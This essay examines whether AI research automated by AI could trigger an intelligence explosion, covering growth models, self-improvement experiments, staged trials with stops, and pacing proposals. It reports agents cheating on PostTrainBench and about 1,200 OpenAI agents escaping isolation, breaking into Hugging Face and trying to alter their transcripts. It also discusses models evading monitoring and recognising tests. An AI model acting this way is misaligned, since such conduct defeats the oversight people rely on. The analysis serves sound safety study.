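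Other speed-ups are real but temporary. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of the tasks AI can complete has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. A company can raise that share from almost nothing only once. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, but moving compute from one stage of training to another could still have contributed.

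### Telling the two outcomes apart

A one-off speed-up fits both outcomes. To see what would separate them, suppose that a company's pace is now twice the old one. Suppose also that its staff and compute keep growing fast enough to triple research effort every year, which is roughly the rate Ho and Whitfill found at OpenAI, and that this growth used to be just enough to hold the pace steady. The growth rule then predicts a different future for each strength of the feedback, measured here as a share of the threshold:

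| Strength of the feedback | Pace now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (AI's help stays at today's level) | 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 (the upper end of Naam's estimate) | 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 2 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 1 (the threshold) | 2 | 6 | 18 |

In the last row, AI's growing help cancels the growing difficulty, so all the extra staff and compute go towards increasing speed. The calculation holds the strength of the feedback constant, but Cunningham and colleagues say it has been rising, so the real path could move from one row towards another.

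Repeating METR's assessment in late 2027 could easily distinguish the last row from the others, but distinguishing 1.4 from 2.3 would require a more precise measurement than the first assessment provided. A pace that rises with each new generation of models would be evidence for an intelligence explosion, especially if staff and compute were growing no faster than before.

Bayes' rule shows how far such evidence should move anyone. Suppose someone gives an explosion and a fizzle equal odds. They think there is a 60% chance of seeing the speed-up grow over the next few generations if an explosion is coming, and a 30% chance if it is not. After seeing it grow, they should believe in an explosion with probability

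(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.67.

The strength of the evidence depends only on how many times more likely it is under an explosion than under a fizzle. Evidence that is twice as likely under an explosion raises a 50% estimate of the chance of an explosion to 67%, and a 10% estimate to 18%. A single doubling of the pace is weaker evidence. If it had a 90% chance under an explosion and an 80% chance under a fizzle, it raises a 50% estimate only to 53%. Anyone who thought a fizzle would bring no visible acceleration should have raised their estimate much more.

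The share of Anthropic's code written by AI, the share of its work that is lightly supervised and its staff's reports of higher productivity all reflect the same tools in the same company, so it is easy to count the same evidence more than once. Three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of two, would raise a probability of 50% to 89%, but these three together justify a much smaller increase.

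The forum post *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* lists in advance what its author would find convincing:

| Observation | Strength |
|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating after the supply of chips nears its limits | Strong |
| A good trial, or a study that separates labour from compute, shows gains that compound | Strong |
| Researchers with few chips keep making large contributions to algorithms | Strong |
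| Companies with less compute keep up with rivals through talent | Medium |
| Automated coders greatly raise productivity | Weak |

The first item is strong evidence because it rules out the main alternative explanation. When the stock of chips is growing quickly, a shorter doubling time could come from more experiments instead of more AI labour. Large gains from automated coders rank low because the author expects the main constraint after full automation to be research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. By this standard, most of what companies have published so far is weak evidence. METR measured the pace of improvement and looked for other causes, so its assessment is stronger.

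The post gives less reason to hope that we could see a ceiling in advance, because we can learn little from current progress about how hard it will be to find untried ideas. Its author still expected fairly decisive evidence by 2030 about a fast takeoff.

A commenter objected that even the strong items might be irrelevant, because an explosion might depend on some mental ability that AI systems can increase but people can't, such as learning from far fewer experiments. We could then learn nothing about it by measuring human research, or AI that works much as people do, just as no one could have learned how fast COVID-19 would spread by studying the years before it. The author replied that early automated research will probably resemble human research on a large scale, so low returns now should make the first rounds of compounding, and therefore an explosion, less likely. That seems right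 for an explosion that builds up from today's methods. The reply is weaker for one that starts with a new kind of ability, but the people predicting it then need some evidence that such an ability exists.

Chan and colleagues propose that companies report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors. To detect an explosion as it begins, they suggest tracking the share of research contributions that AI makes and the pace of improvement in algorithms. To judge beforehand how likely one is, they want data on how much compute, data, slow processes and hard-to-automate tasks limit research, along with better estimates of r. Those estimates require companies to break down their research spending into people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Some companies already publish a few of the indicators voluntarily, but they choose which ones. Because companies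 use new systems internally first, research could become largely automated before anyone outside could tell.

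## Which small experiments could test the feedback without starting it?

After estimating r, Ho and Whitfill concluded that theory and historical statistics had little more to offer. They argue that researchers would now learn more from experiments, because an experimenter can change one variable and hold the rest constant. They propose three experiments, none of which requires AI systems to run AI research.

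| What researchers vary | What they measure | Result that favours an explosion | Result that favours a fizzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each researcher's compute budget, at random | How much each one improves AI software | People with little compute do almost as well | Output falls roughly in step with compute |
| The size of the training runs that test new methods | Whether gains in small runs hold in large ones | Small runs reliably pick out the best methods | The best methods stand out only in the largest runs |
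| Training data and algorithms, separately | How much of the progress comes from each | Mostly algorithms | Mostly data |

### Random compute budgets

It is hard to tell from company records what extra compute achieves, because the teams with the best ideas may also get the most chips. Allocating compute at random removes that problem. Whitfill and Wu's two models of company spending gave opposite answers, and they planned randomised trials to measure the elasticity of substitution, σ, directly. No results seem to have appeared yet.

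To estimate σ, a trial has to vary labour as well as compute. Suppose the two have equal weight, and some teams get four times as many researchers but no more chips. Their research effort rises 1.6-fold if σ is 0.5 and 2.25-fold if σ is 2. Telling these apart would take many teams, because research output also varies a lot for other reasons. After full automation, labour could grow far more than fourfold, so a trial on people would support a forecast only if σ stayed the same far outside the range tested. AI agents allow a wider range, since a laboratory can put one agent or a thousand on the same problem while holding the compute for experiments fixed.

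### Do small runs predict large ones?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, come closest to running the second experiment. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and they asked where that gain came from. They took a small modern model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same score. Most of the newer components improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

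They then trained two designs at a range of sizes. One was the Transformer, which underlies today's language models, and the other was the LSTM, which it replaced. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extended to the compute of 2023, the trend implies these gains:

- 352-fold from switching to early Transformers
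- 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and amount of data
- 2.6-fold from everything else they included

Multiplied together, these factors come to about 3,360. The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both depend on how much compute a developer has.

Much of the apparent stream of new ideas may therefore have been a few ideas whose benefits grew as developers bought more chips. That would be evidence against an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. The 2.6-fold gain that doesn't depend on scale is about 9% a year. This matches the lowest of the four efficiency rates in Tadepalli's model and would put r near 0.1.

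I think that reading is too pessimistic, because a company that already owns many chips gets the full benefit of a better design as soon as it finds one. If a developer in 2023 had still been using LSTMs, switching would have brought the 352-fold gain without any new chips. A fixed stock of chips only prevents designs already in use from becoming more valuable. We don't know how often automated researchers would find another design as good as the Transformer, and two large changes in eleven years are too few to estimate a rate. Because large changes are so rare, a six-month randomised trial would mostly measure small improvements and would probably miss the ones that matter most.

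The 352-fold figure is uncertain. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, and the 2023 estimate is for runs more than 100,000 times larger. Anson Ho calls this extrapolation heroic in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. When they varied the difference in slope between the two designs by 25% either way, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the explained progress.

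Small training runs can overstate or understate how much an innovation will help at scale. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Training a model to reason at length would probably have been wasted on one as small as GPT-2, but it became very important for larger models. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

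These findings favour a fizzle, but they describe how well people choose and interpret experiments. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought AI labour could get significantly more out of limited compute, for example by designing experiments better and running them at smaller scales. Someone could test this by giving AI agents and human researchers the same results from small runs and asking both to predict which methods will work best in larger ones. If each new generation of agents predicted better, compute would become less of a bottleneck.

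Ho and Whitfill concede that checking whether a method works at the largest scale takes a training run at that scale, which only a few companies can afford. Some forecasts assume an answer instead of testing for one. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that algorithmic progress follows investment in compute, which rules out a software-driven intelligence explosion. If compute grows as OpenAI projects, AI systems in their model reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay shows how much the forecast depends on that assumption, but it is not evidence for a fizzle.

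Ho thinks earlier estimates of r need two corrections. Many were based on software efficiency improving threefold a year, but his best guess is about tenfold, which would raise r. They also counted gains from larger training runs as the result of research, and correcting that would lower r. He now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, though he doesn't rule one out.

### Data or algorithms?

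Patel and Han ran a small version of the third experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest scale, the 2025 data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the 2025 recipe by a factor of 3.7.

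Using both together saved about 15-fold, much less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two figures. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern: the gains they measured separately multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. A tally of improvements measured one at a time will therefore overstate progress, whether people or AI systems find them.

Ho and Whitfill had said beforehand that a large role for data could make them think an explosion less likely. Patel and Han's result gives that view some support, since most of their datasets are selections from the same web crawl, and people can refine a fixed stock of text only so far. But they also report forecaster Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could make this kind of progress themselves, by training models on different selections and comparing the results. Ho had already suggested that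 progress from data may depend less on training compute, in which case better training tasks alone might drive an explosion. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow an explosion but not stop it.

The result therefore doesn't favour either outcome until someone finds out whether AI systems can keep improving the data. A follow-up could let agents select or write the training data over several rounds and measure whether each round adds as much as the last.

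The split between data and recipes may also differ in large models. Small models have little capacity to spare, so they benefit more from clean text. Many improvements to model design are meant to keep very large training runs from failing, and experiments with small models don't measure that benefit.

### Loops that already run

The three proposed experiments examine parts of the feedback. Several groups have also built small versions of the whole loop.

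One of the simplest experiments is STOP, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2024. It starts with a program that uses a language model to improve other programs, then gives that program its own code to improve. According to *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose from round to round when GPT-4 was the language model and fell when the model was weaker. The same loop can succeed or fail depending on the model, so a failure with today's models would be weak evidence about better ones.

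Whitfill and Wu report that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent that runs on the company's Gemini models, found algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1%. This is a real but small improvement to the process that produces such agents, and halving training time would take 69 cuts of that size. Because it is a single round, it also doesn't show whether the next cut would be easier or harder to find.

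Other systems, such as SICA and Gödel Agent, run for many rounds. They rewrite their own code, and the rewritten agent takes part in the next round, according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026). But *What Improves, Who Drives It* points out that a series of better agents does not show that the process of improving them is getting better. An agent might become much better at fixing software without becoming any better at redesigning agents.

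Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at the company Weco AI tried to measure that difference in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). Their system, AIDE², uses one research agent to rewrite another. The rewrites leave the language model unchanged and alter the code around it, which controls what the agent tries next and what it remembers. Every new version gets the same tasks and the same budget in dollars, and is graded on data withheld from it. The best version so far becomes the starting point for the next rewrite.

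In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, or about 0.011 per accepted rewrite. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. The accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so after the first two, each took between 8 and 22 steps. Two other complete runs found only two and four improvements. Progress did not accelerate, but this run was not a fair test of acceleration, because the human-built agent proposed every rewrite and was never replaced in that role by the improved agents.

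In what they call the "ignition test," Srikanth and colleagues let the improved agent from step 47 propose the rewrites and compared it with the human-built agent, in three runs of 50 steps each from the same starting point. The improved agent's runs ended at an average grade of 0.780, and the human-built agent's at 0.782. The improved agent reached its final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs are too few to rule out luck. The researchers call the result inconclusive and say that a decisive test would cost too much.

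The right comparison is between the improved agent and the agent it would replace, because it tests whether a better researcher is also better at producing researchers. If the improved agent clearly won, that would be evidence that gains compound, at least for this kind of code. So far, the two seem about equally good at producing researchers.

### Agents that train other models

Agents can also improve a model by training it. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether they can do post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent gets a small model, one GPU and ten hours. The best agent in the original study scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions released by the models' developers. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model instead of training one.

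Later agents did better. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) list an official score of 34% for Claude Opus 4.8 on a revised version of the test. They measured 36% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on their own equipment. They also trained two open models specifically for this work, using records of leading models' successful attempts to post-train small models. The larger open model's score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, and the smaller one's from 7.7% to 16.5%.

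One round more than doubled both scores, but the models were learning from the work of other AI systems. A second round would need better teachers or a model that can teach itself. Gao and colleagues say they have not had their models train improved successors, though they plan to try. Until they do, nobody knows whether the next gain would be larger or smaller than the first.

### What a plateau would mean

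If one of these loops levels off, the cause may be how its builders set it up. In AIDE², every graded agent ran on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, and better code around a fixed model can improve its results only so far. The main run and both sides of the ignition test ended near 0.78, which might be such a limit. A company that was also improving its models could get past it.

A narrow score can also cause a plateau, or hide one. In AIDE², the grade rose between steps 47 and 85, but the later agent did better than the earlier one on two of four outside benchmarks and worse on the other two. Some of the later gains may have been specific to the graded tasks. Chance also plays a part, because the highest of many noisy grades is usually a little too high.

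Gao and colleagues found a different limit. Their system kept only successful attempts, and attempts at difficult mathematics rarely succeeded, so the models had few such examples to learn from. On a shorter version of the test, the larger model made no progress in competition mathematics. A loop like this improves only where it already has some success. Progress could resume with a somewhat stronger model that occasionally solved the harder problems, since those solutions would provide examples to learn from.

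Better controls would help separate these explanations. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) trains groups of AI agents on their own interactions, and on three of its benchmarks it calls a run recursive only if every released generation beats the one before on unseen tasks. For the card game Hanabi, it adds a control that keeps learning from the games of one fixed generation. If the main run improves more than the control, the newer generations are producing better training material. If both improve equally, the gains come from more training. Similar controls that vary the underlying model and the compute budget would show which of them causes a plateau.

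Small loops can also make an explosion look too likely. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI progress, which works much like Yudkowsky's k and has the same threshold of 1:

reproduction number = effect of better AI on research × share of that effect that reaches the next system ÷ rate at which progress gets harder.

Suppose a one-point gain in ability makes research 18% more productive, while the next point is 15% harder to get. If the whole benefit reaches the next system, the ratio of the two is 1.2. If a quarter of the benefit is lost, the ratio is 0.9. AIDE² loses almost nothing, because accepted code goes straight into the next agent. A company, by contrast, has to evaluate a discovery, combine it with other people's changes and often wait for a new training run.

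Testing an organisation in isolation can instead underestimate the feedback. In Burtsev's model, organisations that learn from one another can sustain growth together even if none could alone. For example, if two laboratories each have a number of 0.7 by themselves and each gains a further 0.4 from the other's work, the combined number is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1 for sustained growth. An experiment on either laboratory alone would measure only 0.7, leading researchers to expect growth to die out.

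Burtsev also explains why these experiments need several rounds. More people and chips can produce rapid progress while the number is below 1, and a process whose number has just passed 1 looks ordinary at first. After five rounds, the gain per round is 1.6 times its original size if the number is 1.1, and 0.6 times if it is 0.9. Researchers would have to measure each round's gain quite precisely to tell these apart, which the ignition test could not do even for one round.

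### Would it be better to study the obstacles?

One reader of Ho and Whitfill's proposal objected that existing machine-learning research probably already covers most of the data they want. The reader suggested examining what prevents AI from doing the real tasks it would have to take over. Possible obstacles include needing too many examples, handling unfamiliar situations poorly, having too few records of people doing the work, and being unable to keep learning on the job. Researchers could then track how quickly AI systems are overcoming each one.

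This would teach us more about when full automation might arrive, and whether it will. It would also correct a bias in the small loops, which mostly use tasks with a quick, automatic score. If AI cannot learn to choose a research direction, its success at rewriting code is weak evidence about the whole process. Even fully automated research could fail to set off an intelligence explosion. A shortage of chips is one of the main reasons it might fail, and the compute and scaling experiments test for that.

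The two approaches overlap most in how many examples an AI system needs. Needing many examples is an obstacle to automating research, and the number needed also helps determine how much can be learned from each experiment. A loop whose agents learned more from each example with every round would be stronger evidence for an explosion than one whose agents only raised a benchmark score.

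## Could an intelligence explosion be started in stages and stopped?

There is a middle course between predicting the outcome from small experiments and letting the whole process run. A company could hand AI research over to AI systems a little at a time, take readings after each step, and stop if the readings looked dangerous, much as Fermi's team did with the first pile. Such a staged trial would need:

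1. a signal that appears before the feedback can sustain itself
2. growth slow enough for people to act on the signal
3. a stop that works
4. no rival who carries on

### Would there be a signal?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that AI may cross a critical threshold without any useful warning. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that a quantity can rise smoothly while its effects change abruptly. Their example is the human brain, which is mostly an enlarged version of a chimpanzee brain and grew gradually, yet only humans went to the Moon.

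Nobody knows which change set humans apart from other animals. It might have been language, abstract thought, or several abilities that each had to be good enough before they worked together. An AI system might likewise lack one ingredient, such as long-term memory, and pull far ahead once a company added it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we can't tell how far a current system is from the threshold by looking at it. They also compare AI to bacteria that double every hour in a dish. The colony takes a day or two to become visible, then covers the dish within hours.

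The bacteria are a weak example because someone with a microscope could count them from the start and work out when they would fill the dish. The hominids are a stronger example because an observer who measured their brains would have seen steady growth and had no reason to expect a Moon landing. Benchmark scores may be like brain size. The effect of AI on research productivity is more like a count of bacteria, since it is the quantity that must grow for the feedback to take hold.

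Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who also expects somewhat better models to have transformative new capabilities that he can't yet identify. Pachocki adds that "we may not be testing for them today." He also expects models to get better at recognising tests, and current methods of auditing them to work less well. Tests and audits could therefore become less reliable just as their results start to matter.

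The case for gradual growth also assumes that the feedback strengthens smoothly. If the feedback passes the threshold slowly, growth just above the threshold is slow too. In Burtsev's example, where the reproduction number is 1.1, the five rounds of modest growth would take two and a half years if each round lasted six months. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before they became generally superhuman, which would give society more time to respond. Even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

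This argument is reassuring only if the feedback keeps strengthening slowly after it passes the threshold. The reaction in the Chicago pile grew slowly because it depended on delayed neutrons, and long training runs may slow AI research in a similar way. If quick improvements to already trained models became strong enough to sustain the feedback by themselves, the long runs would no longer hold it back, and earlier measurements of the overall pace might not have shown the change coming.

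### How far progress runs while people decide

In the first section's example, r is 1.5 and the doublings of software quality take 12, 10.1, 8.5 and 7.1 months. If companies report to a regulator every quarter, a change that happens just after one report would not be reported for three months. If the government then needs six months to decide what to do, up to nine months would pass before anyone acts.

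Suppose the regulator's alarm goes off when the doubling time has fallen to half its original length. That happens at the end of the fifth doubling, which takes six months and leaves software 32 times better than at the start. When the response comes nine months later, software is about 120 times better than at the start, so it has improved almost fourfold since the alarm.

The same delay costs far more if growth is already faster when the signal appears:

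| Length of the doubling that is starting | Improvement in nine months | Improvement in one month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.7-fold | 1.06-fold |
| 6 months | 3-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 3 months | 14-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 1.5 months | about 240,000-fold | 1.6-fold |

The bottom row shows where the process would begin if full automation immediately made research eight times faster, which was Forethought's median estimate. The 240,000 is not a literal forecast, because the final doublings would take about three days each, too little time to train a large model. But progress would probably hit some other limit before the government made its decision.

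A sudden jump of that kind is plausible. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) a day. AI systems use roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day, so OpenAI could do the daily work of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands. This estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

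The right-hand column shows what faster action would achieve, assuming monthly reports and a rule, agreed beforehand, that stops the work automatically. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their responses in advance because progress would outpace normal policymaking. But with measurements as imprecise as METR's, an automatic rule could easily stop the work too early or too late.

### Whether the stop would work

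Yudkowsky's remark that uranium does not look for a way around a control rod, while an AI system might, was speculative in 2013, but there is now some evidence for it. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of computer security tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their activity.

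Those agents broke out of the isolation meant to contain them and tried to alter the records that people would use to check on them. A staged trial needs both isolation and reliable records. Still, going beyond the limits of a test is different from resisting a shutdown. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm.

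People can still switch off the chips as long as no system has copied itself elsewhere. Chan and colleagues suggest giving data centres a way to pause particular research jobs and running some tests on networks with no outside connection.

Stopping AI research also achieves less than stopping a pile. Pushing a rod back in lowers k below 1, but a pause in research leaves the better algorithms in place. When work resumes, the feedback is as strong as before. The pause only gives people time to improve the safeguards.

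OpenAI has shown that a company can stop for a while. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from an isolated training environment. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost."

### Rivals

A company that stops alone may lose its lead. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leader stopped for six months and everyone else kept their pace, its models would fall behind ones that anyone can download. But some followers learn from the leader, so they would slow down too.

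Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic said the leading laboratories would have to take part and have a credible way to show they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he didn't think the call was genuine. OpenAI has proposed an international organisation that could slow development when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

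Checking compliance would be hard. Inspectors can count missiles, but a data centre automating AI research may look much like one serving customers. Chan and colleagues therefore want work on verification tools to start before there is any agreement to verify. They also warn that a state expecting a rival to gain a decisive advantage from an intelligence explosion might threaten or attack that rival first.

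### Proposals for limiting the pace

Chan and colleagues' September 2026 paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, including Pachocki. Besides reporting rules, it asks policymakers to consider conditions that companies must meet before continuing, such as working monitors on their automated research, wider consultation, or a cap on how much capabilities may rise in a given period. It also warns that a government could abuse these powers, for example by slowing down every company except one it favours.

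In November Pachocki proposed basing limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree on a limit and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a stated milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea in the company's post *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary, calls the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

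The way a model splits text into tokens also distorts the measure. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two equally good models predict a passage with the same total error of 14. If one splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 28, their errors per token are 0.7 and 0.5, so the second looks better. Measuring the error per character would fix this.

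Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He shares the aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and published Anthropic's figures. But he thinks using the measure as a limit has three drawbacks, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

One problem with a limit on perplexity is that perplexity reflects only pretraining, not what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining error, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower error than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on pretraining error would have stopped the weaker model first.

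Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer could change its training methods so that the model's perplexity gets worse while its abilities stay the same, and so avoid the limit with almost no disadvantage. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to cause misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

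Ivanov estimates the size of the first drawback in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among open models that reason before answering, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is not sure that this would carry over to the leading companies, but if it did, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The cap would also leave companies free to pursue training whose results are quick to check, which is probably where AI can automate the most research.

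Kaplan would also measure a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last comes closest to measuring the feedback itself.

Anthropic's chief executive prefers to limit the feedback directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for laws that include "speed limits" on AI improving itself. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model help improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

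A waiting period sets a minimum generation time, so it rules out the vertical growth that Ord analysed. Even if all other work took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only four generations a year, and a 14-day wait would allow 26. If every generation doubled software quality, a year's improvement would be 16-fold with the 90-day wait and 67-million-fold with the 14-day wait. Real generations also need time for training, so the difference would be smaller. Older models could keep working during the wait, and each generation could bring a larger gain than the last.

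### If only a trial could settle the question

Even if only a full trial could show whether AI research would lead to an intelligence explosion, the trial might not be worth running. Information is valuable to a decision-maker when it can change a decision, and if nobody can undo the trial, its result comes too late to change the decision to run it.

An example with invented numbers shows the value of a stop and of a preliminary study. A successful trial is worth 100, never starting is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −5,000. The chance of disaster is 5%. A preliminary study would catch eight out of ten disasters without raising false alarms, but the delay would reduce the value of success by 2.

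| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never start | 0 |
| Start now, with no way to stop | −155 |
| Start now, with a stop that works nine times in ten | 70 |
| Study first, with no way to stop | 43 |
| Study first, with the same stop | 88 |

The study misses a fifth of the disasters, but it still turns a terrible gamble into an acceptable one. The bottom row assumes that the study and the stop fail independently. If an AI system able to fool the study could also defeat the stop, both might fail in the same cases. The value would then drop to 68, slightly worse than starting now with the stop alone.

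Waiting also has a downside. If there is no way to stop, studying first is the better choice in this example when the chance of disaster is above about 1 in 2,000. If the loss from delay were 20 instead of 2, the chance would have to be above 1 in 200. People who think disaster is very unlikely and delay is very harmful can therefore reasonably want to go ahead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives a personal reason to take the harm of delay seriously, which is that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he also calls building it too fast reckless. Chan and colleagues say that an intelligence explosion could bring such benefits years or decades sooner, but that AI would eventually help deliver them at its current pace too. Delay would postpone the benefits for society and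 deny them to people who died in the meantime, while a loss of human control might be permanent for everyone.

Delay could also do permanent damage. Amodei opposes a complete halt partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first, which could be very hard to reverse. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't settle whether to proceed or wait, and the choice depends on how likely each disaster is.

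### Who has to prove what

OpenAI's proposal puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to demonstrate "that sufficient safeguards are in place" before passing each threshold. The main argument for this is that mistakes may be impossible to correct. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about thresholds also supports it, because anyone who waits for clear evidence of danger may have no time left to act on it.

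The opposite view is that people who want to restrict research should first show that it is dangerous, because the evidence for an explosion is mixed, delay does harm, and governments can misuse the power to stop research. Also, if only a trial can reveal the outcome, nobody can prove beforehand that a trial is safe, so requiring developers to prove it would ban trials permanently.

That objection is strong against requiring proof that no explosion will happen, but much weaker against requiring proof that monitoring and shutdown work, because developers can test both on present systems without starting an explosion. They could tell agents to try to hide their activity or keep running after a shutdown order, for example, and count how often they succeed. A good result would be less reassuring for much more capable systems, so developers would have to repeat the tests at every stage.

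Someone also has to judge the results. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself when Amodei's company is winning the race.
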